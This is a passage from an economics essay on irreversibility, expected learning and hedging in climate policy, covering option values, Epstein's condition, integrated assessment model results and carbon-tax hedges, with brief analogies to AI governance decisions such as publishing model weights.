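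The 2003 paper allows for learning but has only two periods. In the 2002 working paper, Fisher and Narain plotted the best first-period investment in abatement. It changed by tens of billions of dollars when they varied how easily society could convert capital back into consumption, but stayed between $18.6 billion and $20 billion when they varied how fast the gas decays. Bretteville and Aaheim attribute the new ranking to the length of the period, since the concentration of greenhouse gases changes little in ten years.

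The difference in harm between a permanent gas and a decaying one depends on the time horizon. In a rough calculation, a gas that decays at 2 percent a year loses 18 percent of its quantity in a decade, so a ten-year comparison finds only a modest difference. Over an unlimited future, at a discount rate of 4 percent, the permanent gas does 50 percent more harm than the decaying one. For a pollutant that lasts for centuries, the longer horizon gives a better estimate of total damage, while the shorter one gives a better estimate of what a government loses by waiting ten years, provided that it then acts.

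Fisher and Narain also disagree with Kolstad about what makes capital sunk. They define it by whether society can convert the capital into something else, while Kolstad defines it by how long the capital lasts. These properties can have opposite effects on the decision to invest. Being unable to resell a machine is a reason not to buy it, but a machine that works for 50 years is worth more than one that breaks after ten.

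How a model treats catastrophe also makes a difference. Kolstad assumed that nobody can affect the chance of a disaster. A constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of catastrophe each year, acts like a higher discount rate. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that everything ends, people with a 4 percent discount rate should use 5 percent instead, and so invest less in protecting the future. Pindyck dismissed such catastrophes as having "a very limited effect" for that reason, and included Narain and Fisher's model in his remark.

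But in the versions that Narain and Fisher thought most realistic, the hazard rises with the stock of gas. Cutting emissions then makes the catastrophe less likely as well as reducing ordinary damage. In their 1998 simulations, which let people act on new information, this avoidable risk strengthened the effect of the irreversible gas and counteracted the effect of sunk capital. In the 2003 paper, the risk also raised the best level of investment, though not enough to outweigh the effect of sunk capital. Bretteville and Aaheim cite Asbjørn Torvanger's 1997 three-period model, in which the hazard depends on emissions, and the irreversibility of the climate has the larger effect.

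### The cost of catching up

The models so far assume that society cannot reverse a step at all. Ha-Duong allowed it to change course at a cost. For two decades, governments in his model either cut carbon dioxide emissions aggressively or stay close to business as usual. In 2020 they learn how harmful warming is, and then choose to cap the atmospheric concentration at either 450 or 550 parts per million. The damage is either low or, with a 10 percent probability, 7.8 times as large. Cutting emissions quickly costs extra, because the energy system takes about 50 years to turn over.

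Governments still have a decision to make in 2020 whether they start with early cuts or start slowly, so learning has value in both cases. Ha-Duong defines the option value of early cuts as the value of learning after early cuts minus its value after a slow start. In his central case, these values are 2.89 and 2.64 percent of a year's gross world product, so the option value is 0.25 percent, or about 50 billion dollars at the time. A negative option value would have meant that sunk investment was the stronger consideration.

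In an analysis that ignores learning, early cuts cost 0.51 percent of gross world product more than a slow start, and this difference is their opportunity cost. Counting the option value removes about half of it, but early cuts still cost 0.26 percent more, so the slow start remains the better choice. Ha-Duong attributes this result partly to the model giving governments only two possible first steps. If governments could choose any level of cuts, an option value this large might well lead them to cut somewhat more.

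He then changed one assumption at a time, giving ten cases in all. The option value of early cuts was positive in six, and on that basis he says that environmental irreversibility usually dominates. He selected the cases himself, so the count does not give the probability that the claim is true. The size of the effect ranged from 3 to 70 percent of the opportunity cost.

Early cuts were already the cheaper choice in all four negative cases, and the prospect of learning only reduced their advantage, so these cases don't support waiting. With a discount rate of 3 percent, for instance, governments that start early will choose the lower ceiling whatever they learn, so the news is worth nothing to them. For governments that start slowly, the choice still depends on what they learn, and the news is worth 9.35 percent of gross world product. The advantage of early cuts is 13.3 percent if nobody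 expects to learn and about 4 percent if everybody does. Learning reduced the cost of the wrong first step in all ten cases but never changed which step was right.

Slow-changing capital favors early action in Ha-Duong's model, whereas sunk capital favors waiting in Pindyck's and Kolstad's. Ha-Duong found that the option value of early cuts was −0.30 percent if the energy system turns over in 20 years and 0.63 percent if it takes 200. A government that starts slowly and then gets bad news has to rebuild its energy system in a hurry, which costs more the slower the system is to change. Long-lived equipment can therefore be a reason to wait, because society might buy too much of it, or a reason to start, because society might have too little and be unable to get it quickly. The second problem doesn't arise in Pindyck's model, where the government can end its emissions immediately, at the same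 price per ton, whenever it decides to.

Bretteville and Aaheim keep these adjustment costs separate from the two option values. In their account, a government should act early if the option value of protecting the climate plus the expected cost of catching up after doing too little exceeds the option value of holding back investment plus the expected cost of having done too much. The size of each term depends on the danger. Results also vary among other climate models. Ha-Duong's survey includes one in which uncertainty raises the best rate of emissions control by about half and another in which uncertainty hardly changes it. Some of this variation comes from assumptions about preferences, which can reverse the effect of learning even when only one irreversibility is present.

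How often a government revises its policy also matters. In a separate 2003 model with continuous random change, Aaheim found that each irreversibility could significantly affect the best level of cuts, but that the two tended to cancel out if the government updated its policy often. A government that can revise its policy every year risks less from a wrong first step, in either direction, than one that gets a single chance in 20 years.

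## When expected learning changes today's decision

If two governments face the same danger with the same beliefs and options, but one expects a decisive study before it next sets policy and the other expects to learn nothing, any difference between their best first steps is the effect of expected learning. For the developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, this effect could only favour holding back, because publishing was all or nothing and left no later choice. Economists call it the irreversibility effect when expected learning favours the choice that keeps more options open. The effect can vanish or reverse when a government can choose how much to do in each period. Whether the prospect of knowing more later favours waiting or acting then depends on the rest of the problem.

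### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general test. A decision-maker chooses x₁ today, receives some news, revises the probabilities of the possible states of the world, and then chooses x₂. If p stands for the revised probabilities, the best payoff the decision-maker can then expect is

J(x₁, p) = max Σ pᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ),

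where zᵢ are the possible states, U is the payoff and the maximum is over whatever values of x₂ the first choice still allows. The slope of J with respect to x₁, written J₁, is the marginal value of today's choice, meaning the gain from having done slightly more of it.

In Epstein's sense, one source of news is better than another if everyone who could use it would do at least as well with it as with the other. Better news spreads later beliefs further apart, but their average still equals today's beliefs. For example, a forecaster who says "10 percent" on some days and "90 percent" on others is more useful than one who always says "50 percent", provided both are right on average.

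The effect of better news depends on how J₁ curves as beliefs change:

- If J₁ is convex in p, meaning that it curves upwards, better news raises the best x₁.
- If J₁ is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, better news lowers the best x₁.
- If J₁ is neither, the direction depends on the particular news.

The proof starts at the best x₁, where the average of J₁ over all the beliefs the decision-maker might later hold is zero. If J₁ is convex in those beliefs, spreading them apart raises this average, so doing slightly more of x₁ becomes worthwhile.

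In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. Suppose an acre will be worth either 3 units more as a farm than as a road, or 3 units less, and p is the probability that the farm is worth more. An unpaved acre is then worth max(0, 6p − 3) more than a paved one, since the planner can always pave it later. At p = 0.5 this is zero, but if the planner will learn the truth, it is 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. The function is convex because it is flat and then rises, so a planner who expects to learn should leave more farmland unpaved. Only news that could change whether the planner wants to pave more has this effect. Better information also leads a firm to order less equipment early, even when the early price is lower, if it can add to the order later but not cancel it.

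The irreversibility effect does not always hold for saving. It would predict that people save more if they expect to learn what return their savings will earn, because money spent today cannot be saved tomorrow. Epstein found that the result depends on their relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer, so that doubling someone's consumption divides that value by 2 to the power γ. Better information raises saving if γ is below 1, lowers it if γ is above 1, and makes no difference if γ is exactly 1. Information makes savings more productive, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the saver better off in future, which is a reason to spend more now.

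### Why a stock pollutant can reverse the effect

By the 1990s, several economists had inferred from the irreversibility effect that governments should cut greenhouse gases more if they expected better information. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, the convex or the concave. In the form that Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, give it, society's payoff is

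F(a) + G(b) − xD(a + b),

where a and b are emissions in the first and second periods, F and G are the benefits of emitting, D is the damage from the total stock and x is its unknown severity. If all three functions are quadratic, learning raises the best level of early emissions.

A small example shows why. Let each period's benefit be a − a²/2 or b − b²/2, so that society would emit 1 unit per period if emissions were harmless, and let D be half the square of the stock. Once society learns x, it chooses b = (1 − xa)/(1 + x). The harm from one more unit emitted in the first period is then

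(1 + a) × x/(1 + x).

The harm from an extra unit of early emissions rises less than in proportion to x, because a society that gets bad news cuts its later emissions, which limits the stock. If x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the expected harm is (1 + a)/2 without learning and (1 + a)/3 with it. Expecting to learn therefore makes early emissions less dangerous.

The next table gives the best early emissions for this example and two others. In the last column, society cannot take emissions back, so b cannot be negative.

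| Severity x | No learning | Learning, negative emissions possible | Learning, negative emissions impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 4, equally likely | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 (99 percent) or 51.5 (1 percent) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With a severity of 0 or 4, irreversibility reduces early emissions from 0.43 to 0.33, but a society that expects to learn still emits more than one that doesn't. Irreversibility outweighs the benefit of being able to adjust only in the last row, where the average severity is the same but the worst case is rare and extreme.

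Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect to hold. In the working-paper version, they also added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values in that model, governments should cut emissions less if they expect better information about damages.

Contrary to the usual emphasis on flexibility, Salanié and Treich argue that learning favours first steps that make later mistakes more damaging, such as high early emissions, because a better-informed decision-maker will make fewer mistakes. They also found that the irreversibility effect no longer holds in general when reversing a step is expensive rather than impossible, with a cost that rises smoothly, even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's model with a forest instead of a valley.

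### Prudence and risk aversion

The example treats society as indifferent to risk in its total payoff. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a society that dislikes risk and consumes a product that may turn out to be toxic. Its payoff is

u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, x is the unknown toxicity and δ is the fraction of early consumption that can still do harm later. Prevention means consuming less in the first period. They asked when the prospect of better science justifies more of it.

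The answer depends on two properties of the utility function v:

- **Absolute risk aversion**, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes a small gamble.
- **Absolute prudence**, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly someone wants to save when future income becomes riskier.

Better science brings earlier prevention only if P is at least 2A, because the prospect of it has two opposing effects on consumption now. Society expects to use the product more efficiently once it knows the risk, so it worries less about the future and consumes more now. The strength of this wealth effect depends on A. But society will also respond strongly to the news, consuming much more if it is good, which makes its future exposure more uncertain as seen today. A prudent society prepares for that uncertainty by consuming less now, and the strength of this precautionary effect depends on P.

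The condition is easy to test when relative risk aversion is constant. Then v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or the logarithm of c if γ = 1, and

v′ = c^(−γ), v″ = −γc^(−γ−1), v‴ = γ(γ + 1)c^(−γ−2).

Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. P is at least 2A when γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, that is, when γ ≤ 1. If γ = 2, P is 3/c and 2A is 4/c, so better science justifies less early prevention. If γ = 1, better science makes no difference to early prevention, and Epstein found the same dividing line for saving.

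Gollier and colleagues report econometric estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that it would take a value of about 30 to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. They therefore call their condition "quite restrictive but plausible". They also suggest that learning had little effect in some climate models because the modellers chose logarithmic utility, for which γ is exactly 1.

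Their simulations show how irreversibility changes the result. With γ = 0.5, better information lowered the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when society also could not remove the product from the environment. With γ = 2, better information raised early consumption if society could remove the product. If it could not, early consumption fell slightly over one range of information quality and rose over another.

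The condition P ≥ 2A determines whether better information increases or reduces early prevention only for small risks, risks with two possible outcomes, and a family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. For other utility functions, Gollier and colleagues proved that better information increases early prevention under some risks and reduces it under others.

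Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the irreversibility effect is more common than these results suggest. They pointed out that a problem can fail such a condition and still show the effect. In the last row of the emissions table, for example, the quadratic benefit function has no prudence, yet learning lowers early emissions. The condition is needed to guarantee the effect for every risk in a class, and a government facing one particular risk may not need that guarantee. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later version of the reply, states that the effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility.

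Narain and colleagues also questioned the role of risk aversion. In the standard utility function, γ measures both dislike of risk and reluctance to let consumption vary over time. They simulated Epstein's saving problem with preferences that separate the two, and the irreversibility effect failed only when people were reluctant to let consumption vary over time, whatever their attitude to risk. They considered this a special case, but in the standard function it covers every γ above 1, which is most of the range of estimates that Gollier and colleagues report.

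### When learning makes no difference

Webster asked when expected learning affects today's decision at all. In his two-period model, C₂ is the total cost in the second period, including both abatement and damage, and x₁ and x₂ are the emissions that governments allow in each period. He proved that if

∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0,

the best x₁ is the same whether governments later learn everything or nothing. The equation means that today's emissions do not change the marginal cost of tomorrow's. They may still do great harm tomorrow, but that harm is the same whatever governments choose then, so they can only count its expected value now.

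Webster then tested how large the effect was in an integrated assessment model, a computer model that combines the economy and the climate to compare policies. In the model, industrialised countries first choose a limit on the growth of their emissions for 2010 to 2019, then set a new limit for the rest of the century. The model included uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, how slowly the ocean absorbs heat and carbon, and how costly warming would be. When the probabilities were based on expert judgment, the best first step was to set no limit, with or without learning.

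The two periods hardly interacted in this model. Webster fitted simple cost equations to it and calculated the multiplier that sets the best first-period policy. The multiplier was 0.00738 with learning and 0.00739 without, even when he maximised the uncertainty by making high and low damage equally likely. Learning changed the first-period policy only under extreme assumptions, such as an 85 percent chance of a highly sensitive climate, an 85 percent chance of a slow ocean and at least a 95 percent chance of high damage costs. The expert-based estimate for each of these probabilities was 20 percent.

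The result changed when Webster assumed that early limits on emissions would speed up the development of cheaper clean technology. Expected learning then justified tighter early limits when the chance of high damage was moderate, and looser ones when it was high. He explains this by the regret governments would feel after learning the truth. Governments that expect moderate damage would more strongly regret having prepared too little if the damage turns out worse, while those that expect severe damage would more strongly regret having spent too much if it turns out milder.

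Webster added a crude technology assumption to show the mechanism, so the results do not measure how much learning matters for the real climate. More generally, he argued that the model lacked the interactions most likely to matter, such as a sudden change in ocean circulation. A finding that learning makes no difference is weak evidence if the model leaves little room for learning to matter. Webster thought the policy dispute was really about expected costs and damages, since people who expect cheap emissions cuts and severe warming want to act now whatever they think about future research.

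### A quadratic example of waiting

The results so far concern the best first step. A simpler calculation shows when postponing a measure completely is worthwhile. Suppose a government can carry out a measure only once, and the measure removes a share μ of a danger at a cost of θμ². Here θ is now a fixed cost parameter, and each further reduction in the danger costs more than the last. The remaining damage is αS(1 − μ), where S is the unknown severity and α converts it into money.

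If the government knows S, it minimises θμ² + αS(1 − μ) by choosing μ = αS/2θ, provided that this is no more than 1. The total cost is

αS − α²S²/4θ.

If it doesn't know S, it has to use the average, E[S], and the expected cost is αE[S] − α²E[S]²/4θ. Averaging the cost with knowledge over all values of S gives αE[S] − α²E[S²]/4θ. The difference is what knowing S in advance saves:

α²(E[S²] − E[S]²)/4θ = α²Var(S)/4θ.

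The saving grows with the variance of S and shrinks as θ rises, because a government facing steep costs would do little whatever it learned. In an example with α = 1, θ = 100 and a severity equally likely to be 20 or 180, a government that doesn't know the severity removes half the danger, at an expected total cost of 75. If it learns the severity before acting, it removes 10 percent of the danger when the severity is 20 and 90 percent when it is 180, and the average cost falls to 59. The saving of 16 matches the formula, since the variance is 6,400.

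Waiting for the knowledge is worthwhile only if the extra damage during the wait is less than 16. To relate this to time, suppose that a share λ of the damage happens before the news arrives, and that the measure can prevent only the rest. The expected cost of waiting becomes

αE[S] − (1 − λ)²α²E[S²]/4θ,

and waiting beats acting now only if

λ < 1 − E[S]/√E[S²].

The cost of the measure and α cancel out, so the result depends on how widely S varies relative to its average. If the severity is either 20 or 180, waiting stops being worthwhile once 22 percent of the damage happens during the wait. If it is either 80 or 120, the threshold is about 2 percent.

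These thresholds assume that the government gets only one attempt. Suppose instead that it pays for the measure as it goes and can change μ freely when the news arrives, 20 percent of the way through. Starting at once with μ = 0.5 and then adjusting costs 62.2 on average, while waiting costs 67.2. Acting at once is better however uncertain S is. The best first step is 0.5 whether or not the government expects to learn, as Webster's result implies, because its first-stage choice doesn't affect second-stage costs.

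### What to find out about an AI measure

To apply these results to AI, an analyst must first know whether taking a measure this year would change what later measures cost or achieve. For example, a rule might require developers to pay for outside tests before each release. If next year's tests would cost the same and work as well without this year's, expected learning is no reason either to start or to wait, and the decision depends on this year's costs and benefits. If a licensing office needs years to recruit specialists, however, starting early makes a strict rule cheaper to introduce later. Expected learning may then favour a larger or smaller start, depending on whether underestimating or overestimating AI's danger would do more harm.

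As with emissions, the irreversibility of a step such as publishing a model's weights affects today's decision only if people might later learn something that makes them want to reverse it. In the emissions example, the effect of expected learning on today's decision reversed between two cases with the same average severity, so the chance of an extreme outcome needs its own estimate.

The attitude to risk is harder to specify. Gollier and colleagues measure harm as lost consumption, which suits fraud or lost wages better than a catastrophe that people might not survive. If γ is 1 or more, the standard utility function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the result would depend mainly on how the analyst values the worst case. The analyst also has to specify whose decision it is. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, explain why precautionary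 policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, even where they would be efficient for society.

Epstein's result, like Webster's, assumes passive learning. Both would need changes if a pause in AI development also stopped some of the research that produces the evidence.

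## Near-term hedging in climate policy models

A government that has to set a carbon tax this year needs a specific figure, but the theory so far shows at most whether the tax should be higher or lower. Around 1990, climate modellers began to calculate such figures in search of a hedging strategy, a moderate first step that does tolerably well however the uncertainty turns out. The steel brace on the suspect oak was a hedge, but the household had only three options, whereas a government can cut emissions by any amount.

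### How the calculation works

In its simplest use, an integrated assessment model takes one set of assumptions and finds the best path of emissions over a century or more. To calculate a hedge, the modeller gives each of several scenarios a probability, picks a date on which governments will learn which one is true, and solves for all the scenarios at once. Emissions must follow the same path in every scenario until that date, because governments cannot yet tell the scenarios apart, and can differ between scenarios afterwards.

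Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, set the problem up this way. Let x(s, t) be the share of emissions that governments cut in scenario s and year t, C(s, t) the cost of doing so, p(s) the probability of the scenario and ρ the discount rate. The model minimises

Σ p(s) Σ C(s, t)/(1 + ρ)^t

under two constraints:

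- M(s, t) ≤ L(s), so the concentration of carbon dioxide, M, never exceeds the scenario's ceiling, L.
- x(s, t) = x(1, t) in every year up to the date of the news.

The second constraint turns the result into a hedge. Without it, the computer would solve each scenario separately, which is the learn-then-act benchmark.

A small example with invented figures shows what the shared first step looks like. Suppose the world will need to cut either 100 units of emissions over two periods or none at all, with equal probability, and finds out which after the first period. Cutting a units in the first period costs a², and cutting the rest in the second costs k(100 − a)², where k is high if catching up is expensive. The expected cost is a² + ½k(100 − a)², which is lowest when

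a = 100k/(2 + k).

| Cost of catching up, k | Best first cut if the world surely needs 100 | Average of the two scenarios' best first cuts | Hedge | Extra expected cost of no first cut, compared with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 17 | 20 | 25 percent |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 33 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 75 | 38 | 60 | 150 percent |

The hedge is larger than the average because the two possible mistakes have different costs. When k is 1, missing the best first cut by 10 units costs 200 if the world needs the full 100, and only 100 if it needs nothing. If the cost of a mistake grows with its square, as it does here, then

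hedge = Σ p(s)w(s)a(s)/Σ p(s)w(s),

where a(s) is the best first cut in scenario s and w(s) measures how steeply the cost of missing it rises. The weights here are 2 and 1, so the hedge is (2 × 50 + 1 × 0)/3, or about 33. It equals the plain average only if mistakes are equally costly in every scenario.

The hedge can also fall below the average, depending on the weights. If unnecessary early cuts cost a further 3a² to unwind, the weight on the harmless scenario rises from 1 to 4 and the hedge falls to 17. Planning for the average target also gives the wrong hedge. If the required cut were known to be exactly 50 units, the best first-period cut would be 25, which is too little when the required cut may turn out to be 100.

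### The first estimates

Alan Manne and Richard Richels pioneered this method in climate economics in *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992). As Ha-Duong describes, they considered three possible outcomes: a strict limit on emissions with a probability of 16 percent, a looser one with 24 percent, and no limit with 60 percent. Ha-Duong thought they should also have calculated the best policy if the average limit were known from the start. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the first step is due to uncertainty and how much to the average limit. In the example, this is the distinction between 33 and 25.

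Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two ways to spend the decade from 1992 to 2002. The moderate start relied on energy conservation alone, and the aggressive start added a switch to other fuels. After 2002, governments would follow the cheapest path that kept warming below a chosen limit. Which start was cheaper depended on that limit and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

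| Climate sensitivity | The moderate start is cheaper if the limit on warming is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

For a 2°C limit, the aggressive start is cheaper in the top two rows and the moderate start is cheaper in the bottom two. The table contains no probabilities, so readers can apply their own, but it doesn't identify a single best first step.

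The economist Gary Yohe studied extreme cases for a joint exercise by the Energy Modeling Forum, a group that compares results from different models. *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (Yohe 1996) assumed that policymakers would learn the truth by 2020. A small chance of very high climate sensitivity, very high damage or both roughly doubled the efficient carbon price. By 2020 the price reached up to 18 dollars per tonne of carbon on the median path of emissions, and 28 dollars on a path near the top of the range. In *Hedging and tolerable windows*, Yohe still described the group's results as adding only a small risk premium to the efficient carbon tax. Both descriptions fit because the price was low before it doubled. Eighteen dollars per tonne of carbon is about 5 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

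### Why slow-changing energy systems favour an early start

Ha-Duong and colleagues suspected that such models made it too easy to change course. In their own model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A²,

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the change in x since the year before, and D is the number of years the energy system takes to turn over. Going from no cuts to 20 percent over 20 years means that A is 1 percent a year. Squeezing the same change into ten years doubles A, which quadruples the adjustment cost in each year and doubles the total.

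Their model gave roughly the same results as earlier ones when D was 20 years, a reasonable figure for cars, appliances and power stations. They argued that the real figure was 40 to 60 years, because roads, buildings and cities last longer than power stations, and because new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual potential.

They then assumed that the carbon dioxide concentration would have to stay below 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, each equally likely, and that governments would learn in 2020 which limit applied. The table gives the best emissions cut by 2020, on top of any measures that pay for themselves.

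| Turnover time and discount rate | Ceiling of 450, known from the start | Ceiling of 550, known from the start | Ceiling unknown until 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, 3 percent | 24 percent | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| 50 years, 5 percent | 20 percent | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| 20 years, 3 percent | 23 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| 20 years, 5 percent | 19 percent | 3 percent | 9 percent |

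In every row, the hedge is at least double the best cut for a known ceiling of 550, although 550 is the average of the three ceilings. The hedge can also exceed the average of the best cuts for the three known ceilings. With a 50-year turnover and a 3 percent discount rate, the best cut is 24 percent for a ceiling of 450 and 7 percent for 550. Because 650 is a looser ceiling, its best cut is at most 7 percent. The three cuts therefore average less than 13 percent, while the hedge is 14 percent.

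Inertia has a surprisingly small effect on the hedge in this table. Lengthening the turnover from 20 to 50 years adds only two percentage points. Ha-Duong and colleagues also tried a cost function in which cuts become more expensive only when they outpace the normal replacement of equipment, and with that function the same change adds six points.

The effect on the cost of starting late is much larger. If the ceiling is 450 parts per million and the discount rate is 3 percent, starting in 2020 instead of 1997 raises the total cost by 70 percent with a 50-year turnover and by 25 percent with a 20-year turnover. If the ceiling is 550, the increases are only 10 and 3 percent. Without new policies, the world would pass 450 parts per million around 2030 and 550 around 2065. Delay is expensive when the world may reach the limit before the energy system can change. The same comparison between the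 time left and the time needed applies to AI measures that take years to build up.

They told a referee at *Nature* that waiting can never lower the cost of meeting a fixed ceiling in their model, because a ban on early action only removes options. They also sent the journal results from a version that counts climate damage and does not fix the ceiling in advance. In four of its six cases, waiting until 2020 made cutting emissions cheaper, by as much as 29 percent. But the added climate damage exceeded the saving, and the total cost rose by 2 to 15 percent across the six cases.

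### A carbon tax as insurance

In 2004 Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger calculated a hedge for a world that knew neither its climate sensitivity nor which limit on warming it would eventually want. They used a modified version of DICE, a model of the world economy and climate built by the economist William Nordhaus. Governments would set a carbon tax in 2005, learn everything in 2035 and then adjust. Yohe (2007), in *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy*, gives the probabilities:

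| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (percent) | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The cheapest plan was a tax of 10 dollars per ton of carbon that rose to 33 dollars over 30 years, according to the University of Illinois' *Low-cost climate-change insurance could help ensure better future*. Governments that did nothing for 30 years might be unable to keep warming below 3°C if climate sensitivity turned out to be above 6°C. In the table, the probability of a sensitivity that high is 13 percent.

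Yohe's later chapter uses the same setting to compare complete policies. Values are in billions of 1995 dollars, averaged over the nine sensitivities.

| Policy | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| Hold carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases near 550 parts per million, whatever the news | −1,807 |
| Aim to keep warming below 3°C, and adjust in 2035 | −535 |
| Aim for 3°C until 2035, then drop the limit and follow the best economic policy | +106 |
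| Follow the best economic policy without a limit, and adjust in 2035 | +118 |

The fixed ceiling is the most expensive policy, and warming still exceeds 3°C in more than a third of cases. The temperature limit costs less than a third as much because governments can relax their efforts if the climate proves less sensitive. The hedge is cheap if it turns out to be unnecessary. Aiming for 3°C for 30 years and then abandoning the limit costs about 12 billion dollars more than never having had one (last two rows).

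DICE's damage estimates do not justify the 3°C limit. Without the limit, the model's optimal policy allows 7.6°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 9°C, so the estimated damage from even extreme warming is evidently lower than the cost of avoiding it. Anyone who thinks that a threshold lies near 3°C therefore has to add the limit as a separate constraint, as Yohe did.

### Thresholds and the price of risk

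In *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (2004), Klaus Keller, Benjamin Bolker and David Bradford added a threshold to the model, beyond which carbon dioxide would shut down an ocean current that carries heat to the North Atlantic. They found that large emissions cuts could be worthwhile to prevent or delay even a small permanent loss from the shutdown, including when people expected to learn more. But uncertainty about the threshold could make smaller cuts optimal in the near term. Cuts intended to avoid the threshold may be wasted if it is so close that the world will cross it anyway, or so distant that the world will never reach it.

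In Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the policymaker learns about a climate threshold by warming the planet further and seeing whether it is crossed, rather than by receiving the information on a fixed date. Each safe increase rules out the temperatures already reached. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1°C and 5°C of warming. At 1°C, the next half degree has a 12.5 percent chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 3°C safely, the next half degree has a 25 percent chance, because the threshold must be in the remaining two degrees. In their model, the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered peak warming by up to half a degree.

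Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner found a different price path in *Declining CO2 price paths* (2019). They used a method from finance, where investors pay extra for assets that do well in bad times. Their model treats dislike of risk separately from reluctance to let consumption vary over time. In it, the carbon price starts high, then declines on average as the insurance value of cutting emissions falls and technology makes the cuts cheaper.

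An example with invented figures shows how learning can lower the carbon price. Suppose a ton of emissions has a 90 percent chance of doing 20 dollars of harm and a 10 percent chance of doing 220 dollars, so the expected harm is 40 dollars. Society would also be poorer in the bad case, so suppose a dollar would be worth twice as much to it then. The right price today is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 × 220, or 62 dollars, of which 22 is a payment for insurance against the bad case. Once people know which case they are in, they no longer need the insurance, and the price becomes either 20 or 220 dollars. It therefore falls to 40 dollars on average, although there is a 10 percent chance that it more than triples.

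The hedging tax that Yohe, Andronova and Schlesinger calculated instead rises by about 4 percent a year, because they made it grow at the rate of return on capital. A low starting price in such a study is partly a result of that choice.

Newer computing methods let modellers represent gradual learning instead of assuming that uncertainty resolves on a single date. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, teaches economists to solve climate models with neural networks, including models in which people gradually revise their beliefs about climate sensitivity. Modellers still have to assume what people believe at the start and how informative each year's evidence is.

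### Assumed dates and probabilities

*Fixing global carbon emissions* (Yohe, Malinowski and Yohe, 1998) criticizes hedging studies, including Yohe's own, for basing their near-term results on "arbitrary assumptions about how and when" knowledge would improve.

The best near-term cut depends on when governments learn the ceiling. When Ha-Duong and colleagues moved that date from 2020 to 2035, the best cut by 2020 rose from 14 to 21 percent, close to the 24 percent for a known ceiling of 450 ppm. Under business as usual, the world would have passed 450 ppm before 2035, so governments had to plan as though the strictest ceiling might apply. The model treats any overshoot as unacceptable, so even a very unlikely ceiling constrains early emissions.

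When overshooting has a finite cost, the probabilities matter more. In the example with 100 units and k = 1, if the chance that the world needs the cuts falls from 50 to 10 percent, the hedge falls from 33 units to 9. That is still above the average of the scenario optima, which is now 5, but it is a very different policy from a hedge of 33.

Uncertainty about whether a measure works is a reason to do less. Yohe's 2007 chapter takes this point from William Brainard, who studied monetary policy in 1967. If a policy's effect per unit has mean μ and variance σ², and its errors are independent of everything else, the best setting is

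P = P₀/(1 + σ²/μ²),

where P₀ is the best setting when the effect is certain. A standard deviation half as large as the mean reduces the best setting to 80 percent of P₀, and one equal to the mean halves it. Yohe adds two qualifications. A government with several uncertain measures should usually use some of each, and a measure that it can strengthen when the news is bad deserves a larger role.

In response to the criticism, Yohe concedes that the numerical results are "surely model dependent" and omit many sources of uncertainty. But central banks already insure against unlikely disasters such as deflation without knowing the exact odds, and Yohe argues that doing nothing in the near term is also a policy decision. Ha-Duong and colleagues defend their conclusion by pointing out that uncertainty about the ceiling increased early cuts for every turnover time and discount rate they tried.

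These replies are good answers to anyone who treats inaction as the neutral choice. They are weaker support for any particular tax or percentage, because Ha-Duong and colleagues varied the energy system and the discount rate but kept the same three ceilings, each with a probability of one third. The estimates also depend on the policy being tested. Yohe and colleagues (1998) asked when the world should freeze its emissions, with no later adjustment, and found that freezing them at a pre-2020 level was justified only if a doubling of greenhouse gases would cost at least 5 percent of world output.

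## Which AI commitments cannot be undone, and how soon

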